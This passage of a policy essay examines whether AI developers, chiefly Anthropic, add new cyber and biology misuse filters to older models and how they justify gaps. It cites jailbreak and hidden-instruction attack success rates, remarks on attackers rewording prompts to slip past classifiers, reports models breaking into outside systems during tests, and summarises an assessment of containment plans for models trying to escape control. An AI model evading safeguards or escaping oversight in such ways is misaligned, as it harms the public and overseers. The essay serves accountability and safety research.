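Reactors also run for decades, so a careful analysis that takes a year can still be worthwhile, whereas Opus 4.6 may be on sale for barely a year in total. Replacing equipment in a reactor can mean shutting it down, while a developer can try a text classifier in a shadow deployment and remove it if it works badly. A test designed for expensive and nearly permanent changes is probably too strict for a cheap, reversible one.

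If developers had a duty to add every improved safeguard to their older models, a developer that invented a better filter would have to test it on all of those models, even if the filter itself was cheap. The developer might then delay the filter, or retire models that customers still need. Limiting the duty to safeguards with a substantial benefit would avoid most of this, because small improvements would create no new work. But the duty would still fall hardest on the developers that invent the best safeguards, unless it also applied to competitors that could reasonably adopt them.

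## How do developers justify these decisions in public?

Developers rarely explain why they leave a new safeguard off an older model. They usually explain how they protect their new models, and some of the reasons they give could also apply to older ones. To check those reasons, a reader has to look through several kinds of document, most of which developers wrote for other purposes.

### Where the reasons appear

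| Document | When it comes out | What it usually covers about older models |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | At a model's release | Comparisons with the new model |
| System card | At a model's release | Test scores, as a baseline for the new model |
| Risk report | Every three to six months at Anthropic | All public models, but only catastrophic risks |
| Help page | At any time | Current rules, often without version numbers |
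| Incident report | After something goes wrong | The models involved in the incident |

Developers can disclose a gap in one model's safeguards incidentally, in the launch post for another. The clearest statement that Claude Opus 4.6 had no blocking cyber safeguards is in Anthropic's description of an experiment in the Fable 5 launch post, where few Opus 4.6 customers would think to look.

System cards can be informative about older models in the same indirect way. In its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes the system cards, Anthropic (2026) compares Claude Haiku 5.5, which it released in October, with Haiku 4.5:

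| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Permitted security requests helped with | 88.7% | 98.9% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% |
| Hidden-instruction attacks that succeeded within 15 tries | 83.2% | 7.1% |

In the coding tests, Anthropic ran 61 harmful requests and 61 permitted ones ten times each. It tested both models without the extra safeguards in its products. The results show how much Haiku 5.5 improved. They are also recent public evidence that Haiku 4.5 failed to refuse a third of the harmful coding requests, which is relevant to whether it needs a cyber filter. In the summary, Anthropic doesn't discuss what the results mean for customers who still use the older model.

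The Transparency Hub also shows that a developer can explain its choices in a couple of sentences. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same biology filters as Opus 5, not the broader ones on Opus 5.5, because it estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was no better than Opus 5 at helping to develop new weapons. It gives a similar explanation for Haiku 5.5. Customers can learn from these explanations what protection each model has and why, and Anthropic could write equally short ones for any older model.

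Risk reports come closest to a regular public review of older models. Anthropic's February 2026 edition included a section on models other than the featured one and an appendix listing all Claude models by release date. But according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the August edition, that report introduces three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Hacking by customers is not among them, so even thorough coverage of older models in these reports would not explain why one of them lacks a cyber filter.

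The August report is also 186 pages long, so details are easy to miss. Constantin notes that most press coverage led with Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk, although he considers the missing biology filters on contractor platforms more serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary for security readers, calls the resulting change to the biology rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade". By contrast, thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. Companies have less reason to admit gaps if they are only criticized for doing so.

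Help pages are the most useful documents for customers, but a developer can change one without leaving a record. When Anthropic dropped its promise that existing members of its verification program could keep looser safeguards on earlier models, readers could notice only by comparing the page with an old copy. OpenAI's developer changelog dates each model release. A similar log for safeguards would let customers see when a developer applied a filter to their model.

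Without such a record, users may find out about a change by losing access. Scott reports that several security researchers outside the United States and Europe suddenly lost access to the Blue tier of OpenAI's Daybreak program in August. OpenAI called this a technical error and told them to verify themselves again. Before OpenAI explained this, they couldn't have known whether a fault or a new rule had locked them out.

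Incident reports often describe what went wrong in detail but are vague about which safeguards were in place. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic wrote that its "generally released models ship with safeguards", including classifiers. This is true of Opus 4.6, which had biology classifiers from the start, but a reader worried about hacking could easily conclude that it had cyber classifiers too.

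Members of Congress also had trouble finding out which models Anthropic had checked. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered. (thezvi gave this number as the times models had unintended internet access, but the letter describes it as the number of runs reviewed.) They also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents, which nobody outside the company could judge without knowing which models the review covered.

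### "Other models can already do this"

To support a justification based on marginal uplift, a developer would need to test the older model and its alternatives on the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts, and publish how often each succeeded.

Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, but it was discussing Fable 5 and did not publish success rates. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have cited the UK AI Security Institute's July comparison with open-weight models, which supports the argument better for short hacking tasks than for long attacks.

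### "We test on a weaker model first"

Anthropic said it put its new cyber blocks on Opus 4.7 to test them on a weaker model before releasing a more dangerous one. That explains why the most capable model had to wait, but not why Opus 4.6 didn't get the blocks. If anything, the case for testing on a weaker model also supports including even weaker ones.

This reason also applies only until the trial ends. The developer then knows how the safeguard performs and has to decide where else to use it. Useful evidence would include how many attacks the filter stopped on the trial model, how many legitimate requests it blocked, and what the developer planned to do next.

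Anthropic has reported that its automated attacker completed most of its tasks on Opus 4.7, so the first version of the blocks was fairly weak against a persistent attacker. That might be a good reason not to copy that version to Opus 4.6. But Anthropic appears not to have published a false-positive rate for the Opus 4.7 trial or said whether the results affected its plans for earlier models.

### "The safeguard would block too much useful work"

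A developer can test this claim on an older model by running a shadow deployment on real traffic. The developer should report the average rate of wrongful blocks and how many of the blocked requests came from people doing security work.

The best published false-positive figures are for biology. For cyber filters, Anthropic's launch estimate for Fable 5 also covers other safeguards and doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. There seems to be no public figure for how much a cyber filter would block on any model Anthropic had already replaced. The claim may well be true for Opus 4.6, but outsiders can't verify it.

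### "The older model is below our threshold"

When a developer has a clear threshold and good tests, the best reason for not applying a safeguard is that the model isn't capable enough to need it. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 without the stronger biology protections for this reason. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise ties safeguards to High and Critical levels of ability.

Anthropic often classifies a model by comparing it with a more capable one. It found that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach its higher threshold for biological weapons, so it concluded that the less capable Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 don't either. The same argument works for many older models and would save a lot of testing. But it can't show that a model is below the lower threshold, because the more capable model has already passed that one. Anthropic placed Haiku 4.5 below the lower threshold, so it needs evidence about that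 model itself.

A model's general ability can also be a poor guide to a particular skill. In one part of one test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did. It struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic still had good grounds for its conclusion. But a developer that assumed a small model was worse at everything would have missed the result.

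Small models are also starting to reach the threshold for safeguards. Haiku 5.5 meets Anthropic's lower threshold, so Anthropic released it with biology filters, a year after releasing Haiku 4.5 without them. Better tools may have since made Haiku 4.5 more useful to attackers, so Anthropic could list each model with the date of its latest test and the tools the tester used.

The argument has a different weakness when applied to customers who use Claude for hacking. Anthropic's scaling policy sets no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic can't say that Opus 4.6 falls below one. It can only say that its safeguards match the model's capabilities, which leaves it free to decide case by case what counts as a match.

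### The June statement on Fable 5

Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to justify a safeguard in public when it brought Fable 5 back after the export-control order. Its announcement of 30 June makes several claims, with quite different support:

| Claim | Support in the announcement |
|---|---|
| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique | A figure: over 99% of cases |
| Other models could do the same tasks | The names of the models |
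| The old and new safeguards are extremely strong | The opinion of government testers, without figures |
| All jailbreaks reported so far were minor | Anthropic's own judgment |
| The safety margin is much larger than before | An illustration |
| The new classifier flags more harmless requests | No figure |

How informative the 99% figure is depends on how Anthropic measured it. Even if a filter blocked every attempt in a test, it would take about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%, since 0.99^300 ≈ 5%. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much their wording varied. Blocking 300 nearly identical prompts would show little about whether the filter stops an attacker who words the same request differently.

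The CAISI testers' opinion matters because they were outsiders and had tried both versions of the safeguards. But readers can't use the testers' verdict, which Anthropic reported as "extraordinarily strong", to compare the two versions or to tell what the testers had failed to do.

Anthropic published a figure for the new classifier's benefit but not for how often it wrongly flagged harmless requests, possibly because Fable 5 was still offline and there was no real traffic to measure. A later update with that rate would have helped anyone deciding whether to use the same classifier elsewhere. In the announcement, Anthropic also reported doubling the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, but that doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

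Fable 5's system card already contained much better evidence. It compared the model's safeguards with those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 under the same automated attack. That comparison would have shown readers how much stronger Fable 5's protection was, and it would also have drawn attention to how weak the older models' protection was. The announcement doesn't discuss that weakness or explain why Opus 4.8 was an acceptable fallback.

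The outside checks that Anthropic promised in June also focused on new models. The company offered the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and opened a program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. However, its promise to notify the government about significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns was not limited to new models.

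### Promises about the next model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's standards more clearly on 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic had paused the release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company gave itself six more weeks to improve them and might take longer.

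This is a good public reason because it identifies the problem and Anthropic accepted a downside to fix it. It also fits the company's view that safeguards should match a model's capability, so classifiers that are too weak for the next model may be good enough for the current ones.

All the measures Johnson describes concern new models or how Anthropic trains them, so they don't settle what happens to models already released. If the work succeeds, Anthropic will have better classifiers in January and several released models that use earlier ones. It could then say which of those models will get the improvements. Its embedded outside evaluators, including staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could check the answer if their "employee-like access" extends to older models.

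The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026), a proposal to governments, called for developers to disclose test results, risks and incidents "on an ongoing basis". This would suit older models well, but the proposal requires testing only for the most capable models, so developers might have little new to disclose about a model once its successor arrives.

OpenAI applies the risk processes in its Frontier Governance Framework to covered models that it has deployed externally, and its November account of risk management treats public release as a separate stage. Both give OpenAI a reason to keep reviewing a model after launch, but neither commits it to giving the model a better filter. A safety case could make this difference clear, but it would have to list the assumptions its argument depends on, such as that no attacker has tools beyond those in the tests. OpenAI would then have to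 reopen the case when an assumption stopped being true, even if the model was two generations old.

### What Guidelight measured

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organization that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, assessed how well Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had explained what they would do if a model tried to escape human control.

According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), which retells a TechCrunch report, Guidelight used only public material to grade the companies on six priority practices from its own standard. These included monitoring what models do inside the company, suspending work when suspicious behavior increases, and getting independent checks. Guidelight also looked for a containment plan, which should set out in advance which permissions the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down.

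OpenAI got the highest score, 3 out of 5. Anthropic and Meta came last, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had a plan. OpenAI hadn't published a formal plan for future incidents either. It scored well largely because it had repeatedly stopped work after security incidents and described what had to happen before the work could restart. A company with no such incidents would have had fewer chances to earn that credit.

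Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, was surprised by how little the companies had said about handling a serious incident. Google replied that the assessment didn't reflect all its safety measures, but didn't say whether it had an unpublished plan. OpenAI said it had already used its procedure for restricting a model or taking it offline. Meta declined to say whether it had an internal plan.

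Assodigitale points out that a company without a public plan may still have a private one. The scores therefore show how much outsiders can verify, not how safe the companies are. They are even weaker evidence about older models, because Guidelight asked about models that misbehave, mostly inside the company, while the main worry with an older hosted model is misuse by customers. A developer could have an excellent containment plan and no cyber filters on any model it released before this year.

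The method would still transfer well. An assessor could list every model each developer sells, look for a public statement about each main safeguard, and count how many entries they could fill in. Opus 4.6 would have a clear entry for biology and, since June, one for cyber misuse, while most of Haiku 4.5's entries would be unknown.

### Why not publish a list?

Lawyers may advise developers against being specific in public. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer and founder of the firm Metaverse Law, argues that companies have legal as well as competitive reasons to keep their containment policies vague. If a company makes a very specific public promise and breaks it, someone can sue over deceptive marketing.

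The same concern applies to safeguards on older models. It would be risky to promise "We will add every new cyber filter to all our models within 30 days", because one difficult model could make the developer miss the deadline. But an entry in a list of current coverage, such as "On 1 December 2026, this model had no blocking cyber filter on our own API", states a fact and doesn't commit the developer to anything in the future. Such a list may even be safer than a broad phrase like "Claude Opus and Sonnet models", which a customer could read as covering a model that has no filter.

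Factual statements can turn out to be wrong too. If Anthropic had published a statement in 2025 that biology classifiers checked all traffic to Opus 4, it would have been false for 11 months because of the contractor platforms, and Anthropic wouldn't have known. A developer can reduce this risk by dating each entry, naming the platforms it covers and checking them regularly, which would be worth doing anyway.

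Developers also have a security reason to say less. Anthropic removed some text from a public report on Opus 4.6 because publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Details of how a filter works clearly fall under the first reason, because an attacker who knows what a classifier looks for and what score triggers a block can adjust their prompts until they get through.

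A list of which models have which filters reveals much less, because it needn't mention thresholds, training data or known weaknesses. Serious attackers can learn most of what's on it by sending a few test requests, as Zhipu's staff presumably did before they moved to models with weaker safeguards. Honest customers are less likely to run such tests, so keeping the list secret means they know less than the attackers do.

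Still, the list would help some people misuse a model. A filter on an older model mainly stops casual and unskilled users who don't know which other models lack one, and they could find out from a public list. Listing only the protected models wouldn't solve this, since anyone could work out which ones were missing. This is a good reason to delay an entry for a few weeks while the developer closes a gap, but not to hide a gap that the developer plans to leave open until it retires the model. By then, many attackers will have found the gap, and customers will have had no chance to plan around it.

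A developer can also let outsiders check what it doesn't publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see.

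A reviewer could do the same for safeguards on older models. Anthropic could publish the coverage list with a short reason for each gap, and give the reviewer the attack results and false-positive rates behind those reasons. The reviewer could then say whether the evidence supports each reason without helping anyone get past a filter.
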